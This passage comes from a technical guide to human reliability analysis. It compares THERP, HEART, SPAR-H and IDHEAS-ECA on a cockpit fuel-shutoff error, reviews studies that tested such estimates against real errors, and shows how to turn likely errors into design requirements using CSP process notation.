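| Optimum, dynamic task | × 1 | × 2 |
| Moderately high, step-by-step task | × 2 | × 4 |
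| Moderately high, dynamic task | × 5 | × 10 |
| Extremely high | 0.25, whatever the task | 0.25, whatever the task |

In a dynamic task, the person has to keep responding to a changing system. Very low stress doubles the error probability because a bored operator pays less attention. For a novice under moderately high stress, the error probability for the switch task rises from 0.006 to about 0.024. Swain and Guttmann call the estimates for any stress level other than optimum highly speculative.

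The analyst then considers recovery. According to the handbook, a second person who checks the work with a written procedure misses an error about one time in ten, which would reduce the 0.006 to 0.0006. The checker misses one in five without written material, and one in a hundred when the check is hands-on and involves measurement. An alarm can also lead to recovery, but less reliably when others are sounding. The handbook gives the probability of failing to respond to a given alarm as 0.0001 if it sounds alone, 0.05 if it is one of ten and 0.25 if it is one of more than forty.

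Every value has a range around it. For the error of choosing the wrong switch, the range is 0.001 to 0.01, which covers differences between plants and people as well as uncertainty in the handbook's estimate.

### Dependence

Multiplying 0.006 by 0.1 to calculate the benefit of a check assumes that the checker's failures are independent of the operator's. Swain and Guttmann say the most common error in these analyses is failing to consider dependence between tasks and between people. They define five levels of dependence. In the formulas, N is the probability that the second action fails, considered alone, and the result is the probability that it fails given that the first has failed.

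The table applies them to the example from the previous section, in which a technician has a 0.01 probability of closing the wrong valve and a 0.1 probability of missing the error when checking.

| Dependence | Formula | Second failure if N = 0.1 | Both failures | Second failure if N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.23 | 0.0023 | 0.15 |
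| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.0055 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.0100 | 1 |

The formula for moderate dependence can be written as 1/7 + (6/7)N. In effect, the first failure causes the second action to fail in one case out of seven, and the second action has its usual chance of failing in the other six. Making the checker more careful therefore has a limited effect, because however small N becomes, a moderately dependent checker still misses at least one error in seven and a highly dependent one misses at least half. Using a different person, place or source of information could do more, because it lowers the dependence.

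The formulas have little effect after a success. If N is 0.01 and the dependence is moderate, success in the first action lowers the probability of failure in the second only to 0.009.

Choosing the level takes judgement, but the handbook gives some rules. When two people work from one procedure, one reading and checking while the other acts, the analyst should assume high dependence. The check on the switch task then leaves an error probability of 0.006 × 0.55 = 0.0033, so it removes less than half of the errors rather than nine-tenths. If several people check the same work one after another, the analyst should give credit for no more than two of them.

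The handbook assumes that the operator on duty is alone for the first five minutes of an emergency. A shift supervisor then arrives, with moderate to high dependence on the operator. After 20 minutes a third person arrives, with high to complete dependence on the other two, who have probably already agreed on an explanation.

### HEART

J. C. Williams developed HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, in Britain in the mid-1980s. It is quicker than building an event tree of small steps because the analyst matches the whole task to one of a few generic types. Each type has a nominal error probability, ranging from 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed to 0.00002 for a task in which an automated system backs up the person.

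The analyst then chooses from a list of error-producing conditions. Each has a maximum effect E, the most by which it could multiply the error probability. The analyst also judges what proportion w of that maximum applies, from 0 to 1. The formula is:

HEP = nominal value × [(E₁ − 1) × w₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × w₂ + 1] × …

If w is 0, the term in brackets equals 1 and the condition has no effect. If w is 1, the term equals E.

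In a common textbook example, an inexperienced operator has to isolate a bypass route in a plant. The nominal error probability is 0.003, the value for shifting a system to a new state by following a procedure with some checking.

| Condition | Maximum effect | Proportion | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Having to use a technique opposite to the usual one | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
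| Misjudging the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

Together, these conditions multiply the nominal value by about 90, giving an estimate of 0.27. The manager can use the list to decide where to start, because removing the need for the opposite technique would cut the estimate to a sixth of its value. However, the formula does not cap the result at 1, so an analyst who ticks every condition that seems plausible can soon reach an impossible probability.

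### SPAR-H

Analysts use SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) mainly for nuclear plants. The NRC's 2011 guidance for its risk analysts divides the work into five steps. The analyst decides whether the event involves diagnosis, action or both, rates the performance-shaping factors, calculates the probability of error, accounts for dependence, and applies a minimum value.

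The nominal error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Diagnosis includes most kinds of thinking about what to do, and action covers simple execution, such as pressing a button. If an event involves both, the analyst adds the two results.

SPAR-H has eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the human–machine interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Boring and Blackman explain that each factor's multipliers typically correspond to nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and that some factors also have a multiplier for better than normal performance. Most of the multipliers derive from THERP, so agreement between the two methods is not independent confirmation of either.

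If no more than two factors are adverse, the analyst multiplies the nominal probability N by C, the product of all the multipliers. If three or more are adverse, the analyst uses a correction:

HEP = N × C / [N × (C − 1) + 1]

The correction keeps the probability below 1. For a diagnosis with a poor interface (× 10), low experience (× 10) and high stress (× 2), the plain product would be 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is impossible, while the corrected value is 2/2.99, or about 0.67. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds of an error (the probability of an error divided by the probability of success) by C.

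Because the correction applies only when there are at least three factors, adding a factor can lower the estimate. With only the poor interface and the low experience, the same diagnosis would get no correction, and the result would be 0.01 × 100 = 1. Adding high stress lowers it to 0.67. An analyst who gets a very high value should treat it as "likely to fail" and not rely on the exact number.

*The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* presents the adjustment as a way to reduce double counting of influences that several factors share. It has little effect when the probability is low. For example, it lowers a plain product of 0.06 only to 0.057, so if an analyst has rated the same cause under two headings, the estimate still includes nearly the full effect of both.

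### IDHEAS-ECA

The NRC's newest method is IDHEAS-ECA. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra describe it in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (October 2022). It differs from SPAR-H in how it models the task, accounts for time and calculates the probability of error.

The analyst identifies the critical tasks in an event and asks how each could fail in five kinds of mental or physical work: detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and co-ordinating between teams. These five categories replace SPAR-H's simpler division into diagnosis and action.

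IDHEAS-ECA also separates running out of time from making an error with enough time. In the tank example from the section on automation, an operator needed five minutes to find the cause of a fault and close the inlet. If that time is normally distributed with a mean of five minutes and a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, an operator with eight minutes will be late about 2% of the time, and one with four minutes about 75% of the time. The analyst combines the probability of running out of time with the probability of the other errors.

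Three of the method's 20 factors set the base probability: how familiar the scenario is, how good the information is, and how complex the task is. The analyst combines their contributions with the formula for independent events, so 0.01 and 0.02 give just under 0.03. The other 17 factors modify the base, and their effects add instead of multiplying. Multipliers of 10, 3 and 2 would have a joint effect of 1 + 9 + 2 + 1 = 13, while SPAR-H would multiply them to get 60. The choice between adding and multiplying can therefore change an estimate more than fourfold, even when analysts agree about the task.

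The NRC commissioned a review of this part of the method. The review examined whether there is a sound basis for separating base probabilities from modifiers and for adding the effects, drawing on the literature and on interviews with developers of other methods. The NRC also documents the data behind the method in 27 tables, including separate ones for combined factors, dependence and recovery.

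Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *InSight-R*, treat IDHEAS-ECA as representative of the current generation of methods, but they find its criteria for rating an interface vague and think it relies too much on expert judgement. The report describing IDHEAS-ECA is not a regulation, and SPAR-H and THERP are still in use.

### Three estimates for the valve check

The estimates below are for a pilot turning the red handle instead of pulling the silver lever when the instructor calls for the check. They exclude the same error when closing the valve, which is less likely if the pilot keeps a hand on the lever.

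The conditions on the day of the accident help in choosing the factors. Air Force Times' *Pilot shut off fuel supply leading to October 2025 Skyraider II crash* (2026) reports that the trainee had more than 2,300 flight hours and was an evaluator pilot on another aircraft, the U-28, but had few hours in the OA-1K. He was also having trouble with his helmet and intercom settings. The Aviationist reports that he was handling communications, the autopilot and the cruise checks at about the same time, which the investigators called task saturation.

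The closest match among THERP's control-room values is 0.003, the probability of selecting the wrong control in a group of identical controls identified only by labels. Without adjustment, this is the estimate.

In HEART, the task fits the type used in the bypass example, which also has a nominal value of 0.003. Two error-producing conditions apply. Unfamiliarity has a maximum effect of 17, so at a proportion of 0.1 its multiplier is 16 × 0.1 + 1 = 2.6. The lack of an obvious way to reverse the action has a maximum effect of 8, so at a proportion of 0.2 its multiplier is 7 × 0.2 + 1 = 2.4. The estimate is 0.003 × 2.6 × 2.4, or about 0.019.

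With SPAR-H, the analyst treats the error as one of action, which has a nominal probability of 0.001. The hidden lever counts as a poor interface (× 10), the pilot's experience is low (× 3), and the stress is high (× 2), which gives a combined multiplier of 60. Since three factors are adverse, the analyst applies the correction, and the estimate is 0.06/1.059, or about 0.057.

| Method | Nominal value | Total adjustment | Estimate | Expected frequency |
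|---|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | 0.003 | × 1 | 0.003 | One check in 333 |
| HEART | 0.003 | × 6.2 | 0.019 | One check in 53 |
| SPAR-H | 0.001 | × 57 | 0.057 | One check in 18 |

### Why the answers differ

The highest estimate is nineteen times the lowest. The difference comes from the adjustments, since the nominal values differ only threefold and SPAR-H has the lowest one. An analyst could reasonably have made other choices with each method.

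| Method | Changed judgement | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| THERP | The controls differ in shape, so a lower value applies | 0.001 |
| THERP | The pilot is a novice under moderately high stress | 0.012 |
| HEART | The check is routine, so unfamiliarity does not apply | 0.007 |
| HEART | Unfamiliarity applies at a proportion of 0.4, not 0.1 | 0.053 |
| SPAR-H | The layout is normal | 0.006 |
| SPAR-H | Finding the lever counts as diagnosis as well as action | about 0.7 |

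The THERP value of 0.003 does not fit the cockpit exactly, because it is for identical controls and these two differ in colour and movement. Swain and Guttmann also reproduce an older value of 0.001 for choosing a switch that differs in shape or location from the right one. That value fits these controls better, but it applies when the person can see both. Since the power lever partly hid the silver one, 0.003 is a defensible compromise.

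Either value is the probability of picking any wrong control, but only one of the wrong controls shuts off the fuel. The older table includes a suggestion to divide this probability by the number of wrong controls close to the right one. If there were three, the probability of turning the red handle would be 0.001 instead of 0.003.

HEART's unfamiliarity condition is for new or rare situations, but crews do this check on nearly every flight. An analyst could justify including the condition because the Block 1 cockpit was new to this pilot, but would then have to guess what proportion of its effect to apply. SPAR-H allows less fine judgement because the analyst has to rate the layout as normal or poor, and changing the rating from normal to poor multiplies the result by about ten.

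The methods also estimate slightly different things. The THERP value is the probability of selecting the wrong control, whether or not someone then corrects the error. HEART's nominal value allows for some checking, and one of its conditions concerns whether the error can be undone. An analyst who counts the shutoff as hard to reverse, because turning the handle back does not restart the engine, is already allowing for part of what happens after the error.

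Estimates also differ depending on whether they are for a typical check or for the check that went wrong. The intercom trouble justifies a stress multiplier for the accident flight. If intercoms usually work, a designer estimating the risk over thousands of flights should leave out that multiplier, and SPAR-H then gives 0.03. Analysts who rate the conditions after an accident may be tempted to include everything that went wrong that day.

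If the THERP analyst treats the pilot as a novice under moderately high stress, which roughly matches the SPAR-H ratings, the THERP estimate rises to 0.012 and the three estimates lie within a factor of five. They agree more closely because the methods were given similar judgements, so the agreement does not show that any of the estimates is right.

The remaining difference hardly affects the decision for this task. Air Force Times puts the damage from the crash at $17.9 million. Even if the error probability is 0.001, the lowest estimate, and only one shutoff in ten destroys the aircraft, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.1 × $17.9 million, or about $1,800 per check. Over 1,000 checks that is about $1.8 million, without counting the danger to the crew. A team could justify changing the controls with any of the three methods, or with a ranking that put this error at the top.

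### Common mistakes

Analysts often multiply the probabilities of dependent errors as if they were independent. The estimated probability of an uncorrected shutoff should stay at 0.003, with no credit for the instructor's check. The instructor sits behind the pilot and may learn of the error only when the engine loses power, which is too late. An analyst who assumed that the instructor misses one error in twenty, the handbook's value for a supervisor watching a novice, would wrongly lower the estimate to 0.00015, or once in about 6,700 checks.

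Recovery after the engine stops also needs its own realistic estimate. The handbook's general failure probability at extremely high stress is 0.25. Its older table, from a study of reactor accidents, gives the probability of failing to act correctly as about 1 in the first minute and 0.9 after five minutes. A crew at 2,300 feet has little time, so assuming that they will restart the engine three times out of four is probably too optimistic.

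Counting the same influence twice, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. HEART has separate conditions for unfamiliarity and inexperience. If an analyst added inexperience to the valve check at a proportion of 0.4, the estimate would rise from 0.019 to 0.034, although both conditions would describe the pilot's few hours in the Block 1 cockpit. In SPAR-H, poor layout and low experience partly overlap in a similar way, because a hidden lever matters most to a pilot who has not yet learned where it is. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) studies how such overlaps between SPAR-H's eight factors affect the multipliers. Until an established correction exists, an analyst can write down the evidence for each rating and check that no fact appears twice.

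Analysts can also count dependence twice. The handbook's values for checking other people's work on valves already include it, so an analyst who uses these values should not apply the dependence formulas as well.

Leaving out errors of commission, in which a person does something wrong rather than failing to do something, can matter more than any of these mistakes. In the previous section's example, an analyst who asked only what the pilot might fail to do would miss the red handle and, in effect, set the probability of that error to zero.

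THERP covers some errors of commission, such as selecting the wrong control or turning one the wrong way, and its handbook shows how strongly design affects them. The probability of turning a control in the wrong direction is 0.0005 if the control works as people expect, 0.05 if it works against a strong expectation, and 0.5 if the operator is also under high stress. But the analyst has to think of an error before looking up its probability.

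Xiao and colleagues also find that existing methods handle errors of commission poorly, and propose looking for risky steps in records of what operators do. They recorded people's actions in a simulated digital control room and flagged sequences in which errors were frequent or the work took unusually long. They use a language model to measure how similar the names on a screen are, and treat pairs whose similarity exceeds a set threshold as easy to confuse. An analyst could compare the names of cockpit controls this way, but the comparison would not reveal that one control hides another.

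## How far the estimates can be trusted

The three estimates for the valve check differ by a factor of nineteen, and the calculations can't show which is most accurate. That requires comparing estimates with errors people actually made, which researchers have done several times, mostly for nuclear plants.

### Estimates against counted errors

In the 1990s, Kirwan tested THERP, HEART and JHEDI, a method from the British nuclear industry. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes the design. Kirwan took 30 errors from CORE-DATA, a database of human error rates. The rates for all but one of them came from plant operation or simulator studies. Thirty experienced analysts, ten for each method, had two days to estimate the probabilities of the errors from descriptions of the tasks.

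On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rate, and no analyst scored below 60%. That margin is generous. If the recorded rate is 0.01, any estimate from 0.001 to 0.1 counts as accurate, so an analyst who answered 0.01 every time would score 100% on tasks with rates in that range. The correlations are better evidence because a constant answer would not correlate with the recorded rates. For 23 of the 30 analysts, the estimates had a statistically significant positive correlation with the recorded rates.

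This accuracy is good enough for a rough ranking but often too coarse for a decision about a limit. In the cooling example, the limit is one operator failure in 100 attempts. An estimate of 0.003 meets that limit, but it would still count as a hit if the true figure were 0.03, which is above the limit. The analysts also judged their own accuracy poorly. Their perceived and actual accuracy overlapped by only 23%, and they were too confident about as often as too cautious.

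The tasks in Kirwan's study were mostly like maintenance work, done by habit or by rule. The results therefore apply better to checking a valve than to working out what is wrong with a reactor.

Few researchers have tested the methods outside the nuclear industry. Maguire used HEART to estimate error rates for aircrew who were landing, hovering or in transit, and the estimates came within a factor of ten of rates from US Army safety records. Maguire had to adjust the Army's figures because crews seldom report errors that cause no incident, so the agreement depends partly on the adjustment. If HEART's estimate of 0.019 for the valve check were wrong by a factor of ten, the true error rate could be as high as one in 5 checks or as low as one in 530.

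An estimate can also be close to the actual error rate when the judgements behind it are wrong. In an experiment by Zimolong, 48 people ran a simulated production line under twelve conditions, and the overall error rate was 0.029. THERP gave 0.016 or 0.024, depending on the adjustment, and SLIM, which turns judges' ratings of the conditions into a probability, gave 0.037. All three figures are close, but the judges thought the number of simultaneous tasks would matter most, when motivation and the amount of information mattered more. Their ranking of the twelve conditions by difficulty had a correlation of only 0.38 with the actual ranking. A manager who followed their advice would have spent money on the wrong factor. The judges had no expertise in the method, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how specialists would perform.

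### Predicting what reactor crews would do

For the NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), 13 teams of analysts predicted how 14 licensed crews would perform in the Halden project's reactor simulator in Norway. The researchers who assessed the crews had not seen the predictions, and the crews did not know what would happen in the simulations.

The study used two accidents, each in a simple and a complicated version. In the first, a tube broke inside a steam generator, a vessel in which heat from the reactor boils water for the turbine. In the second, the steam generators lost their water supply. The researchers defined 15 possible crew failures, such as not isolating the broken generator in time.

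The estimates for a single failure varied widely, even though every team had the same detailed description. With the highest and lowest estimates for each failure excluded, the rest still spanned up to two orders of magnitude for the broken tube and about one for the lost water supply. No method gave consistently high or low estimates, so an analyst cannot assume that a method such as SPAR-H will err on the safe side.

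The most serious problem was optimism about the hardest tasks. A team from Mexico's national university used ASEP, a shortened form of THERP, and made these estimates for the broken tube:

| Failure | Crews that failed | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing reactor pressure too slowly, simple version | 1 of 14 | 0.004 |
| Reducing reactor pressure too slowly, complicated version | 2 of 14 | 0.025 |
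| The hardest failure in the scenario | All | 0.025 |

The team gave the same probability of failure to a task that most crews managed and one that none did. It had assumed that crews no longer need to diagnose the problem once they start following the emergency procedures, but they had to keep interpreting the plant's condition and choosing between actions as they worked through the steps. When the team included diagnosis in its analysis of the second accident, it identified many more of the conditions that mattered.

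Analysts produced richer accounts when they used methods that involve writing out how a crew could fail, and those accounts often matched what crews did. The accounts did not reliably lead to better estimates, because analysts still had to use judgement to turn them into probabilities.

The study also tested the treatment of dependence. In the complicated version of the second accident, two of the three water level readings were wrong, which hid the cue for an emergency method of cooling the reactor. Seven of the ten crews with usable results started it too late, after the steam generators had boiled dry. Most analysis teams used THERP's dependence model and expected these crews to have trouble with the next step, starting the cooling before the core was damaged, but all seven succeeded.

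Seven crews are a small sample, but their results are enough to rule out high dependence. If dependence had been high, each crew would have had at least a 50% chance of failing again, and the chance that all seven would succeed would have been under 1%. Moderate dependence, with a failure probability of at least one in seven, would have allowed that result about a third of the time. Analysts choose the level of dependence from fixed facts, such as whether the same crew is using the same procedure, but the NRC suggests that the crews recovered because the plant kept changing and gave them new information.

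Small probabilities cannot be checked against the crew results. When none of 14 crews failed, the 90% range for the true probability ran from about 0.0001 to 0.13, and nearly every estimate fell inside it. The researchers therefore gave more weight to whether a team had ranked the failures correctly and foreseen the crews' difficulties.

### Differences between analysts

With one exception, each method in the Norwegian study had only one team, so a poor result could have come from the method or from the people using it. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports a second study designed to separate the two. Nine teams predicted how four crews would perform on an American plant's training simulator. Eight of the teams used four methods, with two teams per method, and the ninth used a mixture.

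Two teams using the same method usually produced estimates within about a factor of ten of each other, though the SPAR-H teams agreed less well. The remaining differences came largely from choices the methods leave to analysts, who decided how finely to divide a task, how long each step would take, whether to give credit for recovery, and how severe a condition was. Some analysts relied heavily on what plant instructors told them, which sometimes made the estimates worse.

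The teams generally ranked the failures correctly, but many again underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest task, which all four crews failed. They also disagreed considerably about the easiest task, which none of the three crews with results failed. Liao and colleagues conclude that the field has no agreed figure for how often a trained crew fails in good conditions. Most methods start from such a figure and multiply it.

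Agreement was better than in the Norwegian study, perhaps because the teams could visit the plant, or because some analysts had learned from the earlier results. Two teams per method are too few to show how much each helped.

Analysts who use the same method can still reach different estimates. In the last phase of the Ispra study, every team used the same task breakdown, but those applying THERP still looked up different tables or chose different rows of the same one. Anyone who receives an estimate should therefore ask which table and row the analyst used, and why.

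### What operator records can add

Records of real work would avoid some of this judgement. The NRC's SACADA database holds results from operators' simulator training. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's HuREX framework is used to extract counts of errors and of opportunities for error from simulator sessions. Both can supply far more observations than a single experiment.

To show with 95% confidence that an error probability is below 0.003, researchers need about 1,000 attempts without an error, because if the probability were 0.003, the chance of 1,000 error-free attempts would be about 0.05. Boring and colleagues point out that running that many simulator trials of one accident is impractical. Pooling training sessions from many plants brings the total closer to 1,000, but only if the tasks and conditions are similar enough to count together. Crews in a simulator also expect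 something to go wrong, so they may be more alert than on an ordinary night shift.

The result can depend entirely on what is counted as an opportunity for error. Suppose, for illustration, that OA-1K crews had done 1,000 valve checks by the time of the accident and turned the red handle once. The estimate would be 0.001, with a 95% range from about 0.00003 to 0.006. This range includes the THERP estimate but excludes those from HEART and SPAR-H. Now suppose that pilots new to the Block 1 cockpit had done only 50 of those checks. For them the estimate would be 0.02, with a range from 0.0005 to 0.11, which includes the estimates from all three methods. A fleet record is useful for checking a method only if it also shows which cockpit the pilot was in and how much practice the pilot had.

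### Simulator logs and language models

Researchers are now trying to get more data from each simulator session. The approach of Xiao and colleagues, described in the previous section, flags unusually slow steps as well as errors. This eases the shortage of data, since people hesitate much more often than they err. But a long delay could also mean that the operator was checking carefully, so someone has to look at what happened.

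Two names on a screen, such as "Main Pump Start" and "Main Pump Shutdown", count as easy to confuse if the language model scores their similarity above 0.8. Each screen's score is the share of its pairs that are easy to confuse. Another measure is meant to show how crowded a screen is, but it is one divided by the number of items, so a designer comparing screens would have to remember that a lower score means a more crowded screen.

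A plant that wanted to use such a tool should test it on sessions that were not used to build it, and count how many later errors occurred at the steps it had flagged. It should also count the flagged steps where nothing went wrong, because a tool that flags every step will catch every error. The 0.8 threshold needs the same test, because names that a language model rates as similar may not confuse an operator who knows them by their place on the screen.

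Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* that combining AI with models of human thinking markedly improves predictions. They list scarce data, opaque algorithms and continued reliance on expert judgement as obstacles. A comparison like Kirwan's, testing the predictions of analysts with and without the AI against recorded error rates, would show how large the improvement is.

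### Whether error can be counted

Some critics object to the idea of an error rate. Hollnagel argues that people do the same sorts of things whether work goes well or badly, and that an outside observer decides which actions to call errors. Dekker holds that "human error" is a judgement people make once they know the outcome, so counting errors means counting those judgements.

The Norwegian results give this objection some support. Seven of ten crews failed to start the emergency cooling before the steam generators boiled dry, but all ten started it before the core was damaged. The researchers' choice of limit therefore changed the failure rate from 70% to zero for the same performance. Zimolong's experiment has a similar weakness. Zimolong counted an error whenever a machine broke down before the participant serviced it, but participants had a reason to delay servicing so that they could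 finish more parts. Boring and colleagues doubt that deliberately taking such a risk is an error.

Stating the limit beforehand, the remedy from the first section, answers much of this objection. We can say without hindsight that a pilot should not cut off the engine's fuel during a routine check. Hollnagel himself developed a method for predicting errors, CREAM, which one of the teams in the Norwegian study used.

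### What the methods leave out

French, Bedford and colleagues (2011), in *Human Reliability Analysis: a critique and review for managers*, accept that the methods can work for repetitive tasks with good data, but object that serious accidents often have other origins, such as a management decision, a shared belief, or a situation that nobody foresaw. They cite a leak at the Sellafield nuclear site in England, discovered in 2005. Signs of a problem had been available for months, but staff explained them away because they believed that such a modern plant could not leak. An analyst could estimate the chance of misreading one instrument once, but this belief affected every reading on every shift, so the repeated checks gave much less protection than independent checks would have.

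The same critics show how this undermines very small probability estimates. If a plant has seven safety barriers and each fails one time in ten, all seven would fail together once in ten million times if the failures were independent. If each failure instead depends moderately on the one before it, THERP's formula gives about once in 70,000, or 140 times as often. Pressure from management can weaken several barriers at once. At Chernobyl, operators under stress to finish an experiment within a fixed time compromised several barriers.

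They also say the operators at Three Mile Island acted sensibly given what they believed was happening. Their account starts the accident with a hydrogen bubble, when the stuck valve came earlier, but this does not affect their point about the operators' beliefs. They conclude that nobody can yet calculate the total risk of a system whose operators may face events outside existing knowledge, and that most technological systems in use are of this kind.

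Practitioners reply that leaving people out of a risk model amounts to assuming they never fail. The Norwegian study has a small-scale example. The NRC's team used ASEP and THERP and left diagnosis out of its model, which had the same effect as setting its failure probability to zero. The team estimated a 0.02 probability that a crew would fail to identify and isolate the broken steam generator when some radiation readings were missing, but half the crews failed. Even a rough figure for diagnosis would have brought the estimate closer.

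This is a good reason to include people in the model, and it also applies to the decisions that French and colleagues describe. If nobody can put a defensible number on such a decision, the analyst can at least list it beside the total as an omission. The omission matters much more when someone claims that a plant will have an accident once in ten million years than when a team is deciding whether a pilot can see a lever.

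### Using the estimates

An analyst should give every estimate a range wider than feels natural. The handbook's range for choosing the wrong switch, 0.001 to 0.01, is roughly a factor of three either side of 0.003, but in Kirwan's test 28% of the estimates were wrong by more than a factor of ten. For a task that involves diagnosis under difficult conditions, the top of the range should be close to 1, because in both simulator studies analysts underestimated the probability of the hardest failures.

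The next step is to check whether the decision changes anywhere in that range. Suppose a guard that would prevent the error in the valve check costs $50,000 per aircraft, and each aircraft does 2,000 checks in its life. If one shutoff in ten destroys a $17.9 million aircraft, as assumed earlier, the guard pays for itself when pilots make the error more than about once in 72,000 checks. The lowest estimate in the previous section was once in 1,000. Even if that estimate were 70 times too high, the guard would still be worth buying.

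Comparing two designs is more reliable than estimating the risk of either. SPAR-H gives an error probability of 0.057 with the hidden lever and 0.006 with a normal layout, while THERP gives 0.003 and 0.001. The probabilities and the size of the improvement differ between the methods, but both give a lower probability for the visible lever. If the nominal value is five times too high, it is too high for both cockpits, so the comparison hardly changes. The effect of the layout remains uncertain, so that is the judgement to examine.

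Analysts should also rank all their estimates and check whether the ranking makes sense. Liao and colleagues suggest comparing tasks by the time available, the difficulty of the decisions, the complexity of the actions and the number of adverse conditions. One SPAR-H team in the American study gave similar probabilities to tasks that its own written analysis described as very different. Teams that did compare their results this way rechecked their calculations and sometimes corrected them.

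If the decision does change within the range, a small simulator trial may settle it. If half of all crews would fail a task, the chance that ten crews would all succeed is about one in 1,000, so the trial would almost certainly expose the problem. If the true probability of failure is 0.003, all ten will succeed 97% of the time, and the team will learn little about the probability. The team would then do better to change the design so that safety no longer depends on that probability.

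## Turning likely errors into requirements on the design

An error-tolerance requirement states what a system must do when a person makes a particular error. An example is "A warning must sound within half a second if the fuel shutoff closes in flight", which an engineer can test by timing the warning. "The pilot must take care not to turn the wrong handle" is not an error-tolerance requirement, because it specifies what the pilot must do rather than what the aircraft must do.

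### Starting from the task

Wright, Fields and Harrison (1994), in *Deriving human-error tolerance requirements from tasks*, proposed a way to write such requirements while a system is still being designed. The designer describes the task, supposes that the operator makes a plausible error at one step, works out what the system would then do, and writes down what it should do instead.

The tanker driver in the first section drove off with the hose still connected. The error is leaving out a step, and its effect is a broken pipe and a release of flammable liquid. To prevent the error, a designer could require the tanker's brakes to stay on while the hose is connected. Alternatively, the designer could assume that the driver will sometimes make the error, and require the hose to part at a weak point and seal both ends if the tanker moves.

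Wright and colleagues wanted an alternative to relying on training. Paul Fitts, who edited the 1951 list of what people and machines do better, had already given designers a reason to look for one. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, he and a colleague found that pilots quite often misread instruments or operated the wrong control, especially when busy, and linked these errors to cockpit design. If a layout causes an error, training one pilot leaves the cause in place for the next. Training also fades, and it has to work every time a busy person does the task. However, an organisation can change its training in a week, while a new control may take years to design, certify and fit.

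The York method extends SHARP, the Systematic Human Action Reliability Procedure, which analysts use to select the human actions that matter to a risk assessment, model them and estimate their probabilities. Wright and colleagues added a notation from software engineering so that the analysis would produce a system property that a programmer could implement. In 1995 they added a fuller account of how errors arise, which let them describe more complex errors.

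### An engine fire drill in CSP

The notation is CSP (communicating sequential processes). *Formal methods use and relevance for the development of safety* classes it among the process algebras, which describe processes running at the same time by limiting how they can communicate. Here the two processes are the crew and the machine.

Wright and colleagues applied the method to an engine fire procedure. The following simplified example uses the drill for engine 3 on the patrol aircraft described in the section on dividing the work. An arrow means "and then", and SKIP means the process has finished.

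CREW = throttle3 → fuel3 → extinguisher3 → SKIP

The crew close the throttle, shut off the fuel and fire the extinguisher. Now suppose that they forget the fuel:

LAPSE = throttle3 → extinguisher3 → SKIP

The extinguisher goes off while fuel still feeds the fire, and each shot works only once. The requirement is therefore that the system must not release the extinguisher until the fuel is off. Written as a process, it is:

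LOCK = fuel3 → extinguisher3 → SKIP

When two CSP processes share an event, it can happen only if both are ready for it. If CREW and LOCK run together, the drill goes through normally. If LAPSE and LOCK run together, the crew close the throttle and press the extinguisher button, but LOCK is still waiting for the fuel to be shut off, so the extinguisher does not discharge and the shot is saved. The pilot then needs to know why the button did not work, so a second requirement is that the display must show that the fuel is still on.

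The notation also brings out a weakness in the lock itself. If the fuel lever jams, the event fuel3 never occurs and the crew can never fire the extinguisher. The designer can add an override, using □ for a choice between two courses:

LOCK = (fuel3 → extinguisher3 → SKIP) □ (override3 → extinguisher3 → SKIP)

A crew that forgets the fuel is still blocked, and a crew with a jammed lever can use the override. But the override adds a control, so the designer has to consider what happens if someone uses it by mistake. LOCK also doesn't cover engine 2, the only one still running. Shutting that engine down is the worst error in the drill, so it needs its own requirement.

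### What a requirement can do

A requirement can make an error impossible, make it harder to commit, reveal it, limit its effect, or leave time to undo it. Fields and colleagues describe lock-ins, interlocks, guards and protections, four devices that limit what a user can do to a system. The table adds warnings and delays, which help people recover from errors.

| What it does to the error | Device | Example | Cost |
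|---|---|---|---|
| Makes it impossible | Lock-in, which stops people leaving out a step | A cash machine that holds back the money until the customer takes the card | The task stops if the person cannot complete the step |
| Makes it impossible | Interlock, which rules out certain sequences or states | A railway signal box that refuses certain combinations of signals | It can block an action that somebody needs |
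| Makes it harder | Guard, which adds effort to a dangerous action | A cover over a switch, or a request to confirm | It slows the action in an emergency, and people learn to confirm without thinking |
| Reveals it | Warning or other feedback | A message that a valve has closed | Somebody has to notice it among other signals |
| Limits its effect | Protection, which lets the person act but restricts the result | Flight controls that keep an aircraft from stalling | A faulty sensor can restrict a pilot who is right |
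| Leaves time to undo it | Delay or undo function | A deleted file that stays in a bin for a month | An intended action takes effect late |

Hussey and Atchison (2000), in *Hazard Analysis of Interactive Systems*, group the measures differently, following Kirwan, into prevention by changes to hardware or software, better recovery, and reducing errors at source through improved procedures, training and interfaces. They consider preventing an error more effective than providing a way to undo it. It is reasonable to look for preventive measures first, but an interlock that blocks the right action in an emergency can do more harm than the error it prevents.

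Guards work better against slips than against mistakes. If a pilot reaches for the wrong control while thinking about something else, a cover interrupts the movement and gives the pilot a chance to notice the slip. A pilot who mistakenly believes that the control is the right one will lift the cover and carry on.

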